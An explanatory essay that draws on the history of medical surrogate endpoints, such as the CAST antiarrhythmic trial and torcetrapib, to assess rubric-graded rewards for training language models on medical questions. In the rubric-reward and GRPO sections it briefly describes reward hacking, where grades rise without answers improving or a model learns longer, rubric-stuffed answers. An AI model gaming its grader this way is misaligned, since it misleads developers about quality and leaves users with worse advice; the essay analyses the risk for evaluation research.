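# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a precedent for rubric-graded AI rewards

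## What surrogate endpoints and rubric rewards are

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they care about, because they can get it sooner or more cheaply. A trial of a blood pressure drug can record blood pressure within weeks, but it may take years for enough strokes to occur to show whether the drug prevents them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same delay. A language model that answers medical questions is meant to improve people's health, but its developers cannot wait to see who recovers before they decide what to change next. Many of them therefore have a second language model, the grader, give each answer a numerical grade using a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. When developers train a model to earn higher grades, the grade serves as a rubric reward.

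In both fields, people measure a substitute and hope it tracks the true outcome, such as survival, recovery or a legal problem that stays solved. Medicine has used such substitutes for decades and has developed definitions and rules for deciding when one is good enough. Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI grade can ask how far those rules apply.

### The medical definitions

The standard definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. In this glossary, a clinical outcome describes or reflects "how an individual feels, functions or survives". A biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal biological process, a disease process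 or a response to a treatment or other exposure. The definition excludes measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Amur's FDA training slides, *Biomarker Terminology*, give blood glucose, tumour size and blood pressure as examples of biomarkers.

A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker used in a trial in place of a direct measure of the clinical outcome. Researchers expect it to predict the clinical benefit or harm, and that expectation has to rest on evidence. The FDA sorts surrogates into three grades by the amount of evidence for them.

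- A **candidate** surrogate is still under evaluation. It cannot support the approval of a drug.
- A **reasonably likely** surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or epidemiology, but too little clinical data to show that it predicts benefit. It can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, and the FDA has required companies that take this route to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. Amur's example is tumour shrinkage on scans in some cancers.
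- A **validated** surrogate has a clear mechanism and clinical data that give strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval with no further trial of the benefit. Amur's example is haemoglobin A1c, a blood marker of long-run glucose levels, in diabetes.

Each of these grades applies to a specific use. Haemoglobin A1c is a validated surrogate in diabetes trials, but that does not make it validated for another disease. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes the public table in which the FDA lists the surrogates it accepts. Each entry gives the disease, patient population, type of approval and how the drug works. The FDA revises the table every six months. It can move a surrogate from accelerated to ordinary approval when better data arrive, or stop accepting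 it when the understanding of the disease changes.

Surrogates are routine in drug approval. Agyeman and colleagues count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient population in which the FDA accepts one. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency based 45 percent of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate. Surrogates have also failed badly, most famously when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to raise the death rate.

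The glossary also distinguishes analytical from clinical validation, which matters a good deal for AI. An assay is the procedure that measures a biomarker, such as the laboratory test that reads glucose from a blood sample. Analytical validation establishes that the assay measures accurately and repeatably. Clinical validation establishes that the measurement identifies or predicts the thing of interest. Showing that a blood pressure cuff is accurate, for example, doesn't show that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes.

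### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each prompt, such as a medical question, comes with a rubric of several criteria, each weighted by importance. The model in training writes an answer, and the grader checks the criteria one at a time, marking each as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

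Some rubrics include penalties, which are criteria with negative weights for things an answer should avoid. The formula then takes the form given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026):

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted one scores 1. "Clip" changes totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1.

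A rubric from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues shows the arithmetic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg, whose blood is dangerously acidic, should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, the unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection can do harm. Suppose two models reply. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq deficit and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the caution, but omits the calculation and the patient's weight and blood values.

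| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 3 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | yes | no |
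| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | yes | no |
| **Points earned, out of 22** | | **9** | **9** |
| **Grade** | | **0.41** | **0.41** |

The two answers tie, although one recommends about five times the dose of the other. The tie depends on the weights. Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with fixed values for each category in their own training runs: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they reworded so that avoiding it earns credit. With those values, Answer A scores 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38, and Answer B, the safer answer, scores 2.6, or 0.49.

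During training, Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt, graded them all, and adjusted the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO makes answers graded above the average for that prompt more likely in future, and those graded below it less likely. An answer graded 0.49 therefore becomes more likely if the average is 0.40, but less likely if it is 0.60. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to give answers that earn higher grades. Those answers may be better medicine, or the grades may rise without the answers improving, which is called reward hacking.

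### Rubrics as Rewards and HealthBench

Two projects from 2025 recur throughout the research on rubric grades, one mainly as a training method and the other mainly as a test.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built the training method and used language models to write nearly all of the criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a rubric from a reference answer for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, producing about 155,000 criteria in all. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the same for about 20,000 science prompts. Errors in the reference answers therefore carry over into the rubrics. In a smaller comparison on prompts that already had physicians' rubrics, the source of the criteria mattered less than one might expect. Models trained on the physicians' criteria scored 34.8% on held-out health questions. Those trained on machine-written criteria scored 35.9% when the writing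 model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not.

The main result is a relative gain of up to 31% on a health benchmark over training with a grader that rates each answer from 1 to 10. The best-performing variant showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of using the formula above. I would discount the 31% somewhat because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final evaluation.

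On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the largest relative gain was 7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the tests cover different subjects, but the GPQA-Diamond figure depends much less on the grader's opinion.

The health benchmark was HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations with about 48,000 criteria, written by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote two of them. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning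 via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can score below zero, and that the overall score weights every conversation equally, however many criteria it has. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own queries. It also adjusts the score for length because an answer's length can influence automated grading, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

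The grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, though that agreement is far from perfect. Agreement is usually measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues tested it on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between one physician and another.

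*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the 60,896 physician judgments behind these comparisons. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, mostly where the answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement. The judgments cover just 34 general criteria shared by many conversations, so any estimate of agreement on the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations is extrapolated from those 34.

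In the FDA's terms, all of this is analytical validation. It tests whether the grader reads the rubric as a physician would, not whether people who receive higher-graded answers do better. A Chinese benchmark gives some reason to keep these questions separate. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to answer 285 of the benchmark's cases and had other physicians mark the answers against rubrics of 30 criteria each. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria. Eleven leading language models, marked by an AI grader on the full benchmark, met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is loose because the markers and sets of cases differed, and most of the physicians were still residents. Still, few people would conclude from it that patients should prefer the models. A busy doctor leaves out much that a rubric rewards, and some of it may not matter to the patient.

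### Three uses of a grade

Developers and researchers use grades to compare systems, to decide whether to release a new version, and to train systems. The same grade can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

Comparing systems is the least demanding use of a rubric score. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results and found that they earned 38.2% of the available points on HealthBench questions. A ranking of systems still holds if the grader is a little too harsh on all of them, but not if it favours one system's style.

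A release decision needs more, because the difference in grades has to mean that this particular change will make users better off. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes one such decision about a healthcare model. A round of training raised the model's score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations. But on the cases that got worse, the scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508, respectively. The developers discarded that round, cleaned the training data and tried again, reaching 0.634 and 0.372. They would have kept the first version if they had looked only at the average scores. Their closer check still relied on grades, and they did not use patient outcomes in the decision.

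Training puts the greatest demand on the link between grade and true outcome, because the model changes after every batch of grades and the link has to hold through thousands of these adjustments, all of which push towards a higher grade. Drug trials have no close counterpart to this, since a pill's chemistry stays the same while the laboratory results come in.

### What corresponds to what

With that exception, the two fields correspond fairly well. In both, "intervention" can mean the thing whose effect is in question, whether a drug or a change to a model.

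| Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|
| Drug | Change to a model, prompt or training run |
| Patient | User |
| Clinical trial | A/B test |
| Laboratory assay | Grader applying a rubric |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Grade |
| Clinical outcome, such as stroke | Whether the user's problem stays solved |

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to the current version of a system (A) or a changed one (B) and compares the results. As in a drug trial, randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. The developer separately chooses what to measure, and many A/B tests measure clicks, ratings or return visits, which are also surrogates. An A/B test matches a trial with a clinical endpoint only if someone follows the users long enough to learn how their problems turned out.

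The comparison between the assay and the grader is the weakest in the table. A nurse measures blood pressure after the patient is due to have taken the drug, so the reading reflects both whether the patient took it and how the body responded. A grader marks the answer before it has affected anyone. The grade doesn't reflect whether the user understood, believed or followed the advice, so it is further from the true outcome than most medical surrogates are.

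A good surrogate endpoint saves a lot of time. The FDA notes that because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces strokes, companies can test new blood pressure drugs faster and on fewer people. AI developers would like the same shortcut in many fields, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, lists rubric benchmarks for medicine, law and finance. If grades can stand in for slow outcomes in such fields, AI systems can improve about as fast as developers can generate and grade answers. Otherwise, developers can't tell whether a model's treatment plans, contracts or research findings are getting better until the patient recovers, the contract is disputed, or another laboratory repeats the experiment.

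## Which surrogates misled doctors and which held up

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns extra heartbeats. After a heart attack, the lower chambers of the heart often produce extra beats. Many patients don't feel them, but by the 1980s doctors saw them as a bad sign. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier research in which patients with more than ten extra beats an hour died at four times the rate of others.

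An association like that could mean that badly damaged hearts produce more extra beats, so getting rid of them would help nobody. Epidemiologists had considered this and thought it unlikely. According to NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a registry entry for an early trial, the more complex extra beats added to the risk of sudden death beyond what the damage seemed to explain. There was also a plausible mechanism, since extra beats can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes without treatment.

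Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes vigorous marketing and gives the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989. But earlier studies of antiarrhythmic drugs had failed to show that they reduced the long-term risk of sudden death, as Echt and colleagues point out.

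The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to settle the question. Its design favoured the drugs. Patients wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours, and those with a weakened heart and at least six extra beats an hour then tried the drugs without blinding. Only people whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, entered the main trial, according to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

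By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had started this process and 1,727 of them (75%) had passed. The investigators randomly assigned these responders to an active drug or a placebo. These patients should have benefited if suppressing extra beats saved lives.

Instead, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that April. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991) and broken down below, covers slightly more patients and differs little.

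| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | **63** | **26** |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs had suppressed the harmless-feeling beats but made fatal rhythms more common. They also seem to have made a second heart attack harder to survive, since most of the other extra heart deaths involved shock or heart failure. The investigators could not say exactly how the drugs did this.

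Deaths were almost the only sign of the problem. Fainting, new heart failure, repeat heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two arms, so a doctor watching for them would have had no warning. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the manufacturers' databases, which covered more than 3,000 patients, gave no indication of the danger either. They also note that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of death from abnormal rhythms. The final figure was 16 in 743, so a drug that prevented every such death could have saved only about 2 patients in 100 over the ten months. Because the possible benefit was so small, even a modest toxic effect was enough to leave patients worse off.

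Doctors had trusted the drugs partly because the patients who responded to them were healthier to begin with. A later analysis of CAST and its successor compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms, and 34% fewer after adjustment for differences such as age and heart function. A cardiologist who compared responders with non-responders in an ordinary clinic would therefore have concluded that suppression worked. Doctors needed a placebo group to see that the drugs were killing some of the responders.

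Patients could appear to respond to treatment even when they took a placebo. *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction* (Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) examined the 100 patients in the pilot study who took a placebo for a year. After one recording, 27% appeared to have their extra heartbeats suppressed, defined as a 70% reduction. After six recordings the figure was 48%, because the count varies so much from day to day that repeated checks eventually find a low one. AI developers who grade many versions of a model and keep the highest scorer have the same problem, since part of the winner's margin is luck.

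The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. The investigators ended that part early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term survival benefit was unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing.

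Philosophers of medicine disagree about the lesson of CAST. On the standard account, the trial shows that statistical evidence from trials should outrank reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Bennett Holman, who regards the episode as a massive case of sponsorship bias, in which the industry's financial interests distorted the evidence. He thinks the case gives too little ground for ranking one kind of evidence above the other. Either reading implies that, before anyone trusts a surrogate, somebody other than the seller has to measure the outcome. The same applies to AI, where the company that sells a model has sometimes also written the benchmark.

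### Blood pressure, a mixed case

Blood pressure has much stronger support as a surrogate than extra heartbeats had. The FDA accepted it on the basis of many stroke trials, and trials have also linked it to heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. In one placebo-controlled trial in older people, treatment based on the diuretic chlorthalidone lowered systolic pressure by 12 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) and cut the incidence of heart failure by 49%.

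Those trials mostly compared treatment with no treatment. In two later trials that compared drugs with each other, the surrogate predicted outcomes less well. ALLHAT, the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial, tested newer drugs, including doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, against chlorthalidone. LIFE, the Losartan Intervention For Endpoint reduction study, compared losartan with atenolol, an older beta-blocker. Both trials were randomised and double-blind. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means the first-named drug did worse, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

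| | ALLHAT: doxazosin against chlorthalidone | LIFE: losartan against atenolol |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24,335 | 9,193 |
| Difference in systolic pressure | 2 to 3 mm Hg higher | 1.1 mm Hg larger fall |
| Stroke | 1.19 (1.01–1.40) | 0.75 (0.63–0.89) |
| Heart attack (in ALLHAT, with other fatal coronary disease) | 1.03 (0.90–1.17) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) |
| Death (in LIFE, cardiovascular only) | 1.03 (0.90–1.15) | 0.89 (0.73–1.07) |

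The table omits the most striking ALLHAT result because it has no counterpart in the main LIFE figures. Over four years, 8.1% of patients on doxazosin developed heart failure, compared with 4.5% on chlorthalidone. The sponsor ended the doxazosin arm in early 2000, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years. *Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* considers how much of the harm the small gap in blood pressure could explain. Judging from earlier trials, an additional 3 mm Hg might raise heart failure by 10% to 20%, but could not double it. The same gap might raise strokes by 15% to 20%, which is about what happened. So blood pressure accounted for most of the difference in strokes but very little of the difference in heart failure.

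Doctors would have found no reason in other laboratory values to avoid doxazosin. At four years, patients taking it had lower cholesterol than those on chlorthalidone (188 versus 196 milligrams per decilitre) and lower blood glucose (118 versus 124). A doctor scoring the two drugs on all three measures could easily have preferred doxazosin, even though it led to more heart failure.

The blood pressure readings were close partly because the doctors were treating to a target. If the assigned drug didn't bring a patient below 140/90, they could add others, and by the fourth year 47% of the doxazosin group and 40% of the chlorthalidone group were taking an additional drug. A surrogate distinguishes less well between treatments when people adjust care to bring it to a fixed value.

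ALLHAT had no placebo group, so its investigators could not tell whether doxazosin caused heart failure or merely failed to prevent it.

LIFE enrolled people aged 55 to 80 with high blood pressure and an enlarged left heart chamber. In *Cardiovascular morbidity and mortality in the Losartan Intervention For Endpoint reduction*, Dahlöf, Devereux and colleagues (2002) report that pressure fell by 30.2/16.6 mm Hg on losartan and 29.1/16.8 on atenolol, but there were 232 strokes on losartan and 309 on atenolol. By ALLHAT's rule of thumb, the 1.1 mm Hg gap in systolic pressure would account for a difference of about 6% in strokes, but the actual difference was 25%. Most of that difference must have come from other effects of the drugs or from chance.

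The advantage was real but small in absolute terms. The drug bulletin arznei-telegramm (2002) calculates that 244 patients would have to take losartan instead of atenolol for a year to prevent one death, heart attack or stroke of the kinds the trial counted. The result also may not generalise. The American College of Cardiology's *Losartan Intervention For Endpoint reduction in hypertension (LIFE) study* (2013) cites three earlier trials in which other newer drugs did no better than beta-blockers and diuretics, and warns against extending the finding to patients at lower risk.

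Blood pressure remains a good surrogate for judging whether treating a patient is better than leaving them untreated, but it doesn't reliably show which of two drugs is better when the readings are only a few points apart. AI developers often face a choice like the one between two drugs, because they have to pick between two versions of a model with nearly equal grades.

### Tumour response in BELLINI

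The usual surrogates in cancer trials are tumour response, meaning that the cancer shrinks or its markers fall, and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows again or the patient dies. Both can mislead, as they did with bevacizumab in breast cancer and, more dramatically, in BELLINI, a trial of venetoclax in multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer).

The 291 patients in BELLINI had already had one to three treatments. All received two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone, and 194 also received venetoclax while 97 received a placebo. The cancer responded in 82% of the venetoclax group and 68% of the placebo group. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. Minimal residual disease, a sensitive count of leftover cancer cells, also improved.

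In March 2019 the FDA warned doctors about deaths in the venetoclax trial. By then, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax (21%) had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). The investigators attributed the excess mostly to infections.

Progression-free survival counts deaths, but it could improve while deaths rose because far more patients had relapsed than had died at that stage. A treatment that prevents many relapses and causes a smaller number of deaths will look good on such a measure. Rubric grades can hide a dangerous error in the same way, as in the sodium bicarbonate example.

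Later results were less alarming. After nearly four years of follow-up, the estimated death rate in the venetoclax group was 19% higher than in the placebo group instead of double, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Patients whose cancer cells carried a particular chromosome change appeared to do well on the drug. Overall, though, the time to relapse had roughly doubled while survival had not improved. Anyone who judged venetoclax on response alone would have expected it to lengthen these patients' lives, and would have missed a danger that showed up within the first two years.

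### HIV viral load

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a patient's blood, is probably the most reliable surrogate in modern medicine. It stands in for AIDS and death, which untreated infection usually takes years to cause.

The ACTG 320 trial, reported in 1997, linked greater suppression of HIV under treatment to fewer cases of AIDS or death. Its 1,156 patients had advanced infection and had already taken the drug zidovudine. Half received two drugs of the same general type, and half received those two plus indinavir, which blocks a different step in the virus's reproduction. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus much further. Over a median of 38 weeks, 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on two. The death rates alone were 1.4% and 3.1%. Other drug combinations followed the same pattern, and the FDA came to accept sustained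 suppression of the virus as grounds for ordinary approval.

Before viral load, researchers used the CD4 count as a surrogate. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and patients with fewer of them are closer to AIDS. The Concorde trial, which reported in 1994, randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine at once or wait until they became ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts, and the difference lasted. After three years, 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. The CD4 count had predicted who would fall ill, but a lasting rise in it did not lead to longer survival.

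Zidovudine on its own holds HIV back only for a while, because resistant strains emerge. The CD4 count reflected the early benefit but poorly predicted how long it would last. Viral load is closer to the cause of the disease, because it measures the virus that destroys the immune system. A drug that keeps the virus suppressed removes most of the threat, however the drug works. But a viral load test doesn't measure side effects, so researchers have had to track those separately.

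### LDL cholesterol, statins and torcetrapib

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol in the blood and deposits some of it in artery walls. Statins lower LDL, and the evidence that this saves lives is among the strongest in medicine. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), 4,444 patients with heart disease took simvastatin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35%, and 182 patients died in the simvastatin group, compared with 256 in the placebo group.

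Dozens of trials followed, and in 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 of them, with about 170,000 participants. For each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL, heart attacks, strokes and similar events fell by about a fifth and deaths from all causes by about a tenth. A company testing another statin could therefore use a blood test to predict the drug's benefit with some confidence.

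Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. It improved two surrogates, lowering LDL and sharply raising high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is often called good cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took either torcetrapib or a placebo in addition to a statin. After a year, HDL was 72% higher and LDL 25% lower in the torcetrapib group.

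The company stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were 25% more common on the drug. The patients had started with LDL of about 2 millimoles per litre, and the drug lowered it by 25%, or roughly half a millimole per litre. If that reduction had the same benefit as it does with statins, they should have had about 10% fewer events.

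Effects that cholesterol tests don't measure explain part of torcetrapib's failure. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by more than 5 mm Hg and disturbed the hormones that regulate salt. Those effects may not be the whole explanation, because a related drug, evacetrapib, largely avoided them and still didn't work. In a trial of 12,092 patients, evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31% and more than doubled HDL, but cardiovascular events were no less common than on placebo. A third drug of this type, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9% in a trial of more than 30,000 people. So the evidence from statins didn't reliably predict the effects of drugs that changed cholesterol by another route, and it didn't indicate that torcetrapib would be deadly.

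The nearest equivalent in AI is a new way of raising the grade. A developer might find that correcting factual errors raises grades and that users do better as a result. That would be little evidence that users also do better when grades rise because a model has learned to write longer answers or to mention every consideration a rubric might list.

### What separates the two groups

In hindsight, the surrogates that held up had several things in common.

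- They lay on the path by which the disease did its harm. HIV destroys the immune system and LDL builds up in arteries, whereas extra heartbeats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart. Causal diagrams, which come in the next section, are a way to make such assumptions explicit.
- Randomised trials had measured the surrogate and the outcome together, and had done so for more than one drug. Before CAST, no trial had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives.
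- The new drug worked in much the same way as the drugs in those trials. A new statin met this condition and torcetrapib didn't. HIV is a partial exception, since viral load held up across drugs with quite different mechanisms.
- The surrogate stood in for a specific outcome. Blood pressure tracked strokes in ALLHAT far better than it tracked heart failure.
- The possible benefit was large compared with any harm the surrogate could not register. Untreated AIDS was nearly always fatal, so a drug could have serious side effects and still save lives. Most patients in CAST would have survived without treatment.
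- The change in the surrogate was large. Nobody should expect a 1 mm Hg difference in blood pressure to settle which of two drugs is better.

These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight. In 1987 most cardiologists would have said that extra heartbeats met the first condition, and both epidemiology and a mechanism supported them. The second condition is the hardest to believe met when it isn't, because it depends on whether the trials exist.

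The cases are also a selected sample, because writers on surrogates return to the same few disasters and have little reason to discuss surrogates that work. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, propose using AI predictions as surrogates in medical studies and recall the "notorious history of failures" of traditional surrogates. Their examples include encainide and flecainide, as well as the bisphosphonates, drugs that increase bone density but also raise the risk of an unusual type of thigh fracture. The 2020 study they cite for that risk estimated that treating 10,000 white women for three years would prevent 149 hip fractures and cause 2 of the unusual ones, so on those figures bone density was a good surrogate.

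People can also generalize too far from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors applied the CAST result, which came from heart attack survivors, to patients with many other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm. The CAST investigators had said they did not know whether the result applied to anyone else.

Selection also hides failures, because a surrogate's failure is discovered only if somebody runs a trial large and long enough to count the outcomes, and for many surrogates nobody has. If the US government had not paid for CAST, encainide and flecainide would probably still have counted as successes in 1990. These cases show how surrogates can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

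## Naming the real outcome and how a better answer would reach it

Anyone who wants to rely on a surrogate should first write down the true outcome and every step by which the treatment could lead to it. Writing the steps down doesn't prove that they hold, since the path from extra heartbeats to death also looked convincing before CAST. But it shows which steps need checking, and for an AI answer, most of them happen after grading.

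### Choosing the outcome

The right outcome depends on what the treatment is for. In a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming gave the example of a painkiller for people with late-stage cancer. Survival matters enormously to them, but they take the painkiller to relieve pain, so a trial should measure pain. Fleming also warned about combining outcomes. Cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack make a sensible combined endpoint because each does irreversible damage. Adding blood clots that cause no symptoms, as researchers often do in studies of hip and knee replacement, makes a change in the total much harder to interpret.

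Rubrics often combine very different items. The sodium bicarbonate rubric, for example, gave five points for recommending the right dose and three for using the patient's weight and blood values. A three-point difference between two models could therefore matter a great deal to the patient or not at all.

An outcome can also be too remote for an answer to affect it measurably. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, note that the outcomes patients care about often reflect many factors at once, which reduces the effect to expect from one treatment. Whether a chatbot's user is alive next year depends far more on age and illness than on anything the chatbot wrote. A developer therefore needs an outcome that matters to the user and that a better answer would measurably change.

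Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden, terrible headache may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). A reasonable outcome to measure is whether that person reaches hospital in time for treatment. A better answer could improve that outcome roughly as follows.

1. The user describes the symptoms, including how suddenly the pain began.
2. The model answers that this may be an emergency.
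3. The user reads the answer, notices that part and believes it.
4. The user goes to hospital.
5. The hospital finds the bleeding and treats it.

A rubric grade covers the second step.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), describe four ways in which a surrogate can mislead.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass the virus to their babies if their CD4 count is high. Interleukin-2, an immune-system drug, can raise the count, but Fleming told the Institute of Medicine forum that this has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus passes. In the headache example, a rubric might give points for explaining what a subarachnoid haemorrhage is. Better models may well explain it more often, but teaching a model to add the explanation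 would not get anyone to hospital sooner.

A treatment may also affect only the path to the outcome that runs through the surrogate, and not the others. Patients who carry drug-resistant enterococcus bacteria in the gut risk bloodstream infections. A trial of an antibiotic against those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to measure instead whether the drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and clearing the gut may not affect those. Likewise, a new version of a chatbot might get better at recognising a haemorrhage from a full description. Its grade would rise if the test questions contained full descriptions, but users who forget to mention that their pain was sudden would be no better off.

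A treatment can also help patients in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells cannot kill bacteria properly. Investigators first planned a short trial of interferon-gamma that would measure bacterial killing, then lengthened it to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so under the first plan they would have rejected an effective drug. Similarly, a chatbot that replies to the headache question with just "Did it come on suddenly?" would score badly on most rubrics for a first answer, although that might be the most useful reply.

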